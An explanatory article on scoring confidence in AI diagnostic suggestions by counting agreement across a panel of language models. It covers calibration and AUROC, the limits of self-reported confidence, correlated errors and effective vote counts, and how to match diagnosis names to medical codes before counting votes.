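# Using agreement among language models to report confidence in diagnostic suggestions

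## What a confidence score for a diagnosis is meant to do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient. They often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Good and bad lists look much the same. A confidence score is a number indicating how far to rely on a suggestion. One way to produce it is to give the same case to several models and count how many agree.

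Suppose that a 34-year-old woman has had three weeks of fever, sore throat, joint pain and a rash that comes and goes. A clinic sends her notes to five models, which return these (invented) lists:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Still's disease | Lupus | Parvovirus infection |
| B | Lupus | Still's disease | Endocarditis |
| C | Still's disease | Parvovirus infection | Lupus |
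| D | Parvovirus infection | Lupus | Reactive arthritis |
| E | Still's disease | Lupus | Lymphoma |

The clinic can tell the doctor how many models suggested each diagnosis. This is the obvious middle course between five separate lists, which she would have to reconcile herself, and a single merged list, which would hide the models' disagreement. Each diagnosis on a list is a candidate. The five models form a panel, which is one kind of ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. A candidate's agreement rate is the share of models that list it, and its first-place share is the share that rank it first. Here, lupus has an agreement rate of 5 out of 5 but a first-place share of 1 out of 5. Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, has an agreement rate of 4 out of 5 and a first-place share of 3 out of 5. The two measures rank different conditions first, so the doctor needs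 to know which measure she is looking at.

Divergence measures how widely the answers for a whole case spread over different diagnoses. It would be zero if all five models had given the same answer. A low-confidence flag marks a candidate diagnosis or a case whose agreement falls below a set threshold. If the clinic required at least four of the five models to share a first choice, it would flag this patient's case.

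So far these are only facts about five models, and the woman may have a condition that none of them listed. To be useful, a confidence score must be related to whether the diagnosis is correct. It can be related in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values.

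Suppose a model diagnoses 100 cases and gets 70 right. A scoring method that gives every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Another method gives 99% to the 70 right answers and 95% to the 30 wrong ones. Its scores are very poorly calibrated, since the answers at 95% are never right, but a doctor who rechecked every answer below 97% would catch all the mistakes.

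Researchers measure the two properties separately. The usual yardstick for calibration is the expected calibration error, which Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, compute by sorting *n* answers into bins according to their stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (number of answers in the bin / *n*) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

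With bins one tenth wide, the flat 70% score has an error of zero. The other score puts all 100 answers into the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.978 and accuracy is 0.70, so its error is 0.278.

The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the flat score gets 0.5 and the other gets 1. Most real scores fall in between. Suppose three right answers have agreement rates of 5/5, 4/5 and 3/5, and two wrong ones have 4/5 and 2/5. Of the six possible pairs, the right answer scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

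A flag depends mainly on discrimination. Its results are reported as coverage (the share of cases left unflagged) and selective risk (the error rate among those cases). Either figure alone can mislead, because a clinic can usually lower selective risk by flagging nearly every case.

### How often the models are wrong

The need for a flag depends on how many errors there are to catch, which varies greatly by task. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. Each case moved in stages from an early differential through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment, and the models had to give every answer that applied to each question. Failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential. On the final diagnosis, they were below 40%, according to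 a HealthDay (2026) news report on the study.

The 80% figure is easy to misread because Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A list with five of the six correct conditions failed, as did a list with none. The same models' overall accuracy across question types averaged between 81% and 90%, which suggests that many of the failed lists were partly right. The researchers also left the optional reasoning settings off, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. The more durable result is probably that the models did worse in the open early stage of a case, when a differential matters most, than at the end.

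Newer models do well when given a list of possible diagnoses. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, 915 difficult cases from published case reports, each with four possible diagnoses. It chose the correct diagnosis in 82.4% of them. It also solved 28 of 34 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For the 33 challenges with a closed reader poll, the correct answer received an average of 31.2% of the votes.

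Multiple-choice tests overstate a model's diagnostic ability, though, because they list the right answer. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol picked the right diagnosis in 40 of the 52 rheumatology vignettes that offered it. Another 18 vignettes did not offer it. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the options, GPT-6 Sol never chose it. In practice, a list of candidate diagnoses may not include the patient's disease, and a score that only compares the listed candidates cannot show that it is missing.

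### Asking a model how sure it is

The confidence score that is easiest to obtain is self-reported confidence, the certainty a model states when asked for it. It needs only one model and one extra line in the prompt. But the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its reply, as text that plausibly follows the question, so "4 out of 5" is not guaranteed to match how often such answers are right.

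In dermatology the number barely moved. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, showed three low- to mid-priced models 318 cases that consisted of patients' own photographs, and asked for a confidence from 1 to 5 with each diagnosis. Confidence in the top candidate averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 for every model and hardly varied from case to case (standard deviations lay between 0.3 and 0.5). Its correlation with the confidence of the dermatologists who had judged the same cases ran from 0.05 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation. A clinic that referred patients whenever the model reported low confidence would therefore miss most of the cases that the specialists found hard. Across all the ranked diagnoses a higher rating did go with more agreement, but even at 5 out of 5, at least one of three dermatologists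 had listed the same condition only 67% of the time for the best model and 47% for the worst. (The yardstick was the opinion of dermatologists, who often disagreed with each other, and not a confirmed disease.)

Older models showed a similar pattern on exam questions. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini et al., 2025) tested 48 of them on 300 board-style questions. Mean stated confidence stayed between 7.99 and 9.58 out of 10, while accuracy ranged from about 30% to 82%. The best AUROC was 0.626. Confidence stayed roughly level as the questions got harder and accuracy fell. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2025) found that 12 models had an average confidence of 76.1% in right answers and 74.4% in wrong ones, a gap too small to use for flagging answers.

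Calibration has improved since then. On 2,000 exam questions, Boie and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, against 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Some of that gain may come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 95% confidence looks badly calibrated when it is right 60% of the time and quite well calibrated when it is right 90% of the time, even though its confidence never helps identify which answers are wrong. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their figures don't show how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

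The recent tests that report AUROC complicate the case against self-reports. GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.768 on the 915 published cases and 0.872 on the 52 rheumatology vignettes. All 23 of the vignette answers that it rated at 0.90 or higher were right, though 23 is a small number. These results are far better than any in the gastroenterology study, so the older verdict should not be carried over unchanged. A panel of five models also costs more than asking one model once, so it has to flag errors better than this to be worth the money.

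The scores are still weak at the top of the scale, where many answers cluster. On the 915 cases, GPT-6 Sol gave 71.1% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 91.1% of those were right. Using that threshold as a flagging rule gives a coverage of 71.1% and a selective risk of 8.9%. On a separate set of 1,373 exam questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that 180 of the model's 237 errors had a stated probability of 0.9 or more. In the simulated conversations of *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 between 95.9% and 99.3% of the time. For the open models, this rating barely tracked the measured probability that the model assigned to its leading diagnosis before it wrote anything.

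A confidence score can also be reliable on average but misleading in some kinds of cases. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was, if anything, slightly underconfident overall. The exception was nine trials in which signs of Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression. The model was right in four of them, with a mean confidence of 72.8% across the nine. Nine trials prove little, but doctors would most want a warning in ambiguous cases like these.

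Nearly all of this evidence comes from exams, written cases and photographs. One exception is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which took place in a working primary care clinic. The model's confidence rose as its conversations with patients went on, but was not associated with the accuracy of its diagnoses.

Models in a panel also use the confidence scale differently, so the same score can correspond to different accuracy. On 200 cases of blistering disease of the mouth, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports calibration errors of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3. The problem extends to models that return a probability for each option directly instead of writing one out. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert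 and colleagues, 2026) compares the most confident answers of two such models on exam questions. Both sets had an average probability of about 0.98, but one was right 98.3% of the time and the other 89.2%. Averaging such numbers across a panel mixes scales that do not match, whereas counting how many lists contain lupus avoids the problem because it does not use the models' confidence scores.

### From pooled physicians to panels of models

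Researchers were using agreement to combine diagnoses before language models existed. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 online teaching cases that physicians and medical students had solved independently, and merged their ranked lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to higher places. Individuals had the right diagnosis in their top three 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine did 85.6% of the time. One of the researchers judged by hand which answers matched. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes software that did the matching on 1,333 cases. Language models made a cheaper version possible called repeated sampling, in which one model is asked the same question several times. Over three identical runs, GPT-6 Sol changed its answer on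 6 of the 52 rheumatology vignettes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced taking the most common answer and tested it on arithmetic and commonsense problems. It also suggested that agreement among the samples, or self-consistency, could serve as an estimate of uncertainty. A panel uses different models instead of repeated samples from one, and Omar and colleagues proposed such ensembles as one remedy for overconfidence.

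Barnett and colleagues showed that a pooled list is more often right than one person's list, but they did not test whether disagreement among the nine physicians marked the cases that the group got wrong. A low-confidence flag depends on that link. Omar and colleagues warned that their own proposal to combine models in an ensemble may amplify false certainty if all the models are miscalibrated in the same way. A simple count has the same problem when there is shared error, meaning that several models or several samples give the same wrong answer. If the woman with the fever and the rash turns out to have lymphoma, the three models that put Still's disease first were all wrong, and their agreement made the wrong answer seem more reliable.

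## Choosing the models and keeping their answers independent

A clinic that wants five answers to one case can ask five models once each or ask one model five times. The second method, repeated sampling, is easier to run because it needs only one supplier, and the answers still vary because a model picks each word partly at random from the likely continuations. The two methods catch different mistakes, so the clinic has to choose between them before deciding how to score the answers.

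### What repeated sampling misses

Asking one model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answer is stable. A model with little information may suggest lupus in one run and endocarditis in the next, which is a useful warning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on this idea. It targets confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which are only some of the false answers that models give. If a model answers lupus ten times out of ten and the patient has Still's disease, repeated sampling does not reveal the error.

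Asking the same model repeatedly does not correct many errors either, at least in one set of medical images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, four models diagnosed the same 94 cases up to 20 times. Taking the most common answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 46 correct cases to 52. It made no significant difference to the other three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 70 correct cases to 68. Some of the remaining errors may still have varied from run to run, in which case a flag based on disagreement could help detect them.

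### Comparing answers across models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, went after the stable errors with a panel. They take one model as the reference, collect several answers from it and from other models, and score how close any two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical. Self-similarity is the average score between the reference model's own answers. Cross-similarity is the average score between its answers and those of the other models. From these they compute:

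aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − self-similarity

epistemic uncertainty = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total uncertainty = aleatoric + epistemic = 1 − cross-similarity

Aleatoric uncertainty here means the model's own inconsistency, which repeated sampling measures. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether this is the right model for the question. Suppose a model answers lupus almost every time, with a self-similarity of 0.95 but a cross-similarity of only 0.60. Its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.05 (1 − 0.95), which looks safe, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.35 (0.95 − 0.60), so the total is 0.40. Self-similarity cancels out when the two are added, so a clinic that compares one answer from each model is already estimating total uncertainty.

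The researchers tested this on five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; leading models are far larger). They used the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks: seven sets of questions, school mathematics, translation from German and news summaries. A larger model judged which answers were correct. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers in each case, either all from one model or two from each of the five.

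The most relevant result is for the most confident answers, the 5% with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty. Among these, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. This difference faded as the models became less consistent. Across all models and tasks combined, total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-consistency alone. The average gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, but only about 0.02 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

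Drawing more answers from one model did not work as well as combining answers from several. On trivia questions, 20 answers from a single model gave AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The paper's main comparison on the same trivia set shows a smaller advantage (0.817 against 0.774 on average), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The epistemic term adds information to self-consistency but cannot replace it, because on its own it did worse than self-consistency on most tasks.

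Disagreement worked best when a question had one right answer that the models phrased alike and their wrong answers varied widely. It worked less well for summaries, where good answers differ. Diagnosis probably falls in between, since a final diagnosis may have one right answer while an early differential can take several acceptable forms. None of the ten tasks was medical, and the models were small, but Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude, which is still not far above chance.

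For larger models, results on exam questions give some support to selecting answers by agreement across models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares this method with one model's self-consistency. With DeepSeek-V3.2 supplying the candidate answers, agreement across models was 6.6 percentage points more accurate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 3.3 points more accurate on the broader MMLU-Pro. The two methods tied on mathematics questions that the models already answered almost perfectly.

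### How correlated errors shrink a panel

A panel catches a model's stable error only if the other models don't repeat it. To measure how much the models' errors overlap, a researcher can run every model on cases with known answers and record 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The correlation *r* between two models' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they get exactly the same cases wrong.

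*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what this does to a group of votes. Suppose that each of *M* models is wrong with probability *p*, so that a single model's 0-or-1 mark has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the errors were independent, the average of all the marks would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. When every pair has correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*M* − 1)*r*. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent models:

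effective number of votes = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

Thirty models with a correlation of *r* = 0.4 are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.4) = 30 / 12.6, or about 2.4 independent votes. Adding more models hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, here 2.5.

| Models in the panel | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
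| 30 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Real panels meet neither condition exactly, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) warns that the result is not a direct ratio of variances when some models err more than others. The assumption of equal correlations may matter less, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, recalculated the number for nine models without it and got 2.16 instead of 2.18.

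The effective number also doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which needs a separate calculation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) provides a formula for questions with two possible answers. It assumes that each model's vote depends on a hidden score and that these scores are correlated. If each model is 80% accurate and the scores have a correlation of 0.4, the error rate approaches about 9% as the panel grows without limit, whereas with independent models it would approach zero.

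Using *r* to assess a low-confidence flag has a further problem, because *r* counts two models as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. If all five models miss the diagnosis and each puts a different disease first, their errors coincide, but the highest first-place share is 1 out of 5, so the flag is correctly raised. The flag fails when the models give the same wrong answer, so the effective number of votes may understate how useful a panel is for flagging.

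### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

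Multiple choice probably inflates these rates, since it offers only a few wrong answers and one of them is often more plausible than the rest. A model that writes its own diagnosis could give hundreds of different wrong answers. Even so, the clinic should expect two models to give the same wrong diagnosis far more often than they would by chance.

Better models do not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models had different developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that removes agreement due to accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement between good models is always high. The measure is

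(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, which suits a flag. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation.

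Measurements from 2026 show the same pattern in newer models. Kohli's nine models, from seven families, judged how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. Five small open models, each with two different prompts, gave ten votes with an error correlation of 0.21, worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4. The correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini is higher still, but it compares the sizes of numerical errors rather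 than right and wrong answers.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is the only one of these projects to compare repeated sampling and a mixed panel on the same scale. It collected 2.51 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models would be worth 1.65. Using different models therefore adds information that repetition cannot, but much less than 30 independent answers would provide.

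These correlations also limit how much voting improves accuracy. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, well below the best model's 90.5%. The main medical study had more encouraging results. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested every combination of five models on 2,133 written cases, and the combinations generally matched or beat their best member. The full panel included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model, and put it first about as often as the best one. One likely reason is that merging five lists brings in candidates that a vote on a single answer would lose. The models tested are now old, and the study measured accuracy rather than flagging. A clinic could also show the doctor its best model's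 list and use the other models only as a check, and then the panel would not need to be more accurate than that model.

### Setting up the panel

**Size.** Three to five models is sensible. In Kohli's panel of nine, the first five models supplied 90% of the effective votes, and Hamidieh and colleagues usually saw the largest gain when they went from two models to three. One reason to prefer five to three is that with three models, the leading diagnosis can only have a first-place share of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which leaves little choice of threshold.

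In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies was the easiest way to get a varied panel and worked better than more complex approaches. The benefit may be small. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tasks. There was almost no difference on a harder set (0.40 and 0.38), and Hossain and colleagues found none among leading models.

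Kim and colleagues found that two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99%. Company names are therefore a poor guide to which models share errors, so the clinic should run its candidate models on past cases with known diagnoses and drop one of any pair that keeps making the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a check that needs no known answers, which measures how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them together. Among 38 models, the most dissimilar pairs had about half as much shared error as the most similar pairs, after correction for chance.

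A less accurate model makes different mistakes, so it can raise the effective number of votes without making the panel better. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the GPT, Claude and Grok trio did better alone, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models had lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did best. A model's value to the panel therefore depends on how accurate it is on the clinic's own kind of case. If the clinic requires four of five models to agree, a poor model can be the one dissenter the rule allows, and a single further disagreement then sets off a false alarm.

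Every model should get the same case text and instructions, and be asked for the same number of diagnoses. Zöller and colleagues did this with their five models. If one model gets the blood results and another does not, they may disagree because of the missing results rather than because the case is difficult.

A shared prompt can also bias all the models in the same direction. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors were correlated across questions when all the questions carried the same worked examples. A referral letter that begins "probable lupus" might similarly bias a whole panel of models toward that diagnosis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models fixate on a first impression in clinical tasks, plausibly because of the prompt's content and order. It is safer to leave out worked examples and,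 where possible, the referring doctor's guess.

Each model should answer before it sees any other model's answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the answers shared stayed almost the same. Giving every model the same retrieved documents can also raise agreement.

The clinic should log the exact version of each model, the date, the prompt and the settings. A developer may replace a model without changing its public name, and a score of 4 out of 5 from the new panel may not be as reliable as the same score from the old one. Chen used fixed, dated versions of the models for this kind of measurement.

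One answer from each of five models costs about as much as five answers from one, if their prices are similar. Clinics that run models on their own computers also have to load each one. In Hamidieh and colleagues' timings, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds for a set of trivia questions. Two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds on one processor and about 78 seconds on five. The panel is most useful when the first model gives the same wrong answer every time. Sampling that model several times and using the others only if its answers vary would save money but miss those cases.

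## Turning the models' lists into a score for each diagnosis

A program has to match the entries on the models' lists that name the same disease, then count the votes for each disease. Counting takes a few lines of code, but matching is harder, and a matching mistake changes the score just as much as real disagreement between the models.

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and three models return these lists (again invented):

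| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Pericarditis |
| B | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism | Heart attack |
| C | Pulmonary embolism | Aortic dissection | Pneumonia |

A pulmonary embolism is a clot in an artery of the lung, pericarditis is inflammation of the sac around the heart, and an aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

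Real replies are less tidy. Model A may have written "PE", and model B "1. Pneumonia (most likely)" or "myocardial infarction". A typical program gets from such replies to a score in five steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that numbering, punctuation and spelling no longer matter.
2. Merge synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".
3. Map each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary.
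4. Count the votes for each code, or weight them.
5. Rank the candidates by their scores.

### Matching names to codes

Zöller and colleagues first removed list numbers and the phrases that models put around an answer, such as an opening "Sure". They then used a tool from the US National Library of Medicine to remove common words such as "of", change British spellings to American ones and plurals to singulars, and identify acronyms. Acronyms can be misread, since "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or pleural effusion, so a clinic should ask its models for unabbreviated names.

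The researchers then looked up each name in SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary of more than 360,000 concepts, over 83,000 of which are disorders. Each concept has one code and a list of synonyms, so the lookup both merged synonyms and assigned codes. A name matched only if it contained exactly the same set of words as one of the synonyms. 78% of the models' diagnoses and 84% of the physicians' matched. When a name matched several concepts, the program gave priority to disorders over other types, such as findings or body structures.

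The program used text embeddings to match the remaining 22% of the models' diagnoses. An embedding represents a phrase as a list of numbers (768 here), and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program compared the embedding of each unmatched name with those of all the SNOMED CT entries and chose the closest. For example, it correctly matched "Chlamydia infection" to "chlamydial infection".

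However, this method always picks the closest entry, so it gives a code even to a vague or nonsensical diagnosis. The researchers also tested the embeddings on the names that had already matched word for word, and got the same code 99.4% of the time. That test was easy because each name had an entry with the same words, so the result gives little idea of how well the method did on names without an exact match.

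A harder test suggests that the closest entry is often wrong. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, had clinicians assign 101 diagnoses codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The closest embedding gave the right code for 71.3% of them. The right code was among the 15 closest for 99%, so the researchers had GPT-4o choose from those 15, which raised accuracy to 93.1%. Most of the remaining wrong codes were close to the right one, such as alcoholic hepatitis for alcoholic steatohepatitis. But "transient fatigue" was matched to "heat fatigue, transient", which ICD-10 groups with heatstroke.

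Coding errors distort an agreement score when two names for one disease get different codes, or when two diseases get the same one. If the program gives every mention of a disease the same wrong code, the count is still right. Lim and colleagues prevented some of these errors by coding each distinct phrase once and using the same table for all their models. Two phrases for the same disease can still get different codes. If the program codes each phrase correctly 93.1% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it codes both correctly only 87% of the time, so about one in eight real agreements between different phrases could be missed.

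One program should also assign the codes for all the lists. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), each model codes its own diagnoses. That is reasonable for testing one model at a time, but in a panel, models that code the same diagnosis differently could appear to disagree.

Asking the models for codes along with their diagnoses takes less work, but the codes need to be checked. The program in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) looks up each suggested code in the official table of the US version of ICD-10 and accepts it if it is a valid billing code. This shows that the code exists, but not that it belongs to the disease the model named. If the code is invalid, the program tries to match the name, first exactly and then approximately, and flags a suggested code that it cannot confirm. A clinic could usefully do the same flagging, because a person can sort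 out a flagged name but will probably never notice if the program forces a match.

People do not always agree on what counts as a match either. Two researchers on the study by Barnett and colleagues judged the same answers, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One difficult case was whether to accept both hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) and parathyroid adenoma (a benign tumour that often causes it).

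### Splitting too finely and merging too broadly

Many diagnoses differ in detail without contradicting each other. In SNOMED CT, "sleep apnea" and "obstructive sleep apnea" have different codes, as *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* points out. If three models put "pneumonia", "bacterial pneumonia" and "pneumococcal pneumonia" first, a doctor would probably say that they agree. But a program that only compares codes finds three candidates, each with a first-place share of 1 out of 3, and flags the case because of this false disagreement.

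If model B in the three lists above had written "bacterial pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia", the agreement rate for pneumonia would have dropped from 3 out of 3 to 2 out of 3, and a sixth candidate would have appeared with 1 out of 3. Something similar happened in one of Lim and colleagues' cases, where GPT-4o suggested "infectious pneumonia" and a small medical model suggested "pneumonia". The two answers received different codes, J16.8 and J18.

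Broader codes are the obvious remedy, but the right level is hard to find. Cutting the codes to three characters still separates J16 from J18. The next level up, J09 to J18, groups the pneumonias together but also includes influenza. Above that are the ICD-10 chapters. The chapter on circulatory diseases includes pulmonary embolism, pericarditis, heart attack and aortic dissection, so models A, B and C would falsely appear to agree on "circulatory disease". The distinction matters because doctors usually treat a pulmonary embolism with blood thinners, which can kill a patient with an aortic dissection.

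The level of detail at which diagnosis codes are matched can change the results a great deal. Lim and colleagues compared 22 models' lists with reference lists for 730 synthetic cases. The overlap score was about 60% when only the chapter had to match, about 30% for three-character codes and 10% to 20% for the most detailed codes. Agreement among a panel's own lists would probably also fall as the codes became more detailed.

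SNOMED CT also records which concepts are types of others, and a program can use these links. When *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* also counted answers one level above or below the correct concept as correct, accuracy rose substantially for groups of every size, so answers at the wrong level of detail must have been common.

When one diagnosis is a type of another, counting votes in one direction is safer than merging the two. A vote for bacterial pneumonia also counts as a vote for pneumonia, but not the reverse. Merging bacterial and viral pneumonia with "pneumonia" would also merge them with each other, even though antibiotics treat only the bacterial kind. With one-way counting, the clinic can report that all three models suggested pneumonia and that one of them specified a bacterial cause. It should also keep the models' original wording,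 so that the doctor can see what the program merged.

Models' lists can still differ widely after matching. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for five diagnoses each, based on what a doctor would know after a first visit from a patient with a rare disease. It merged the answers using the codes of Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases. The 55 suggestions per case still contained 26.7 different diagnoses on average, and two models' lists typically had only one or two in common. Some of this disagreement may come from codes that separate close variants of one disease.

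Finally, the matching must not depend on knowing the correct answer. Barnett and colleagues merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for the wrong ones, which gave the correct diagnosis an unfair advantage in the pooled ranking. In a test of a low-confidence flag, doing the same would make the models seem to disagree more on wrong answers than they did, so disagreement would seem to predict errors better than it does.

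### Counting the votes

If one model lists both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the merged candidate should keep the higher of the two places and get one vote. The program can then compute each candidate's agreement rate and first-place share, and a third score that takes every place on the lists into account:

1/rank score = sum of 1/rank over the models that list it

A diagnosis scores 1 point for each list that ranks it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Pulmonary embolism is first on the lists from models A and C and second on model B's, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 points. Each list is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 points, so the three lists total 5.5, and pulmonary embolism's share is 2.5 / 5.5, or 45%.

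| Candidate | Agreement rate | First-place share | 1/rank score | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 100% | 67% | 2.50 | 45% |
| Pneumonia | 100% | 33% | 1.83 | 33% |
| Aortic dissection | 33% | 0% | 0.50 | 9% |
| Pericarditis | 33% | 0% | 0.33 | 6% |
| Heart attack | 33% | 0% | 0.33 | 6% |

The same three lists therefore give pulmonary embolism a score of 100%, 67% or 45%. None of these figures is the probability that the patient has one. The 45% is especially easy to misread because scores calculated this way can never reach 100%. If all three models had ranked pulmonary embolism first, it would have had 3 of the 5.5 points, or 55%. With lists of five, the maximum is only 44%. If the 1/rank score is instead divided by the number of models, the maximum is always 1, and pulmonary embolism scores 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

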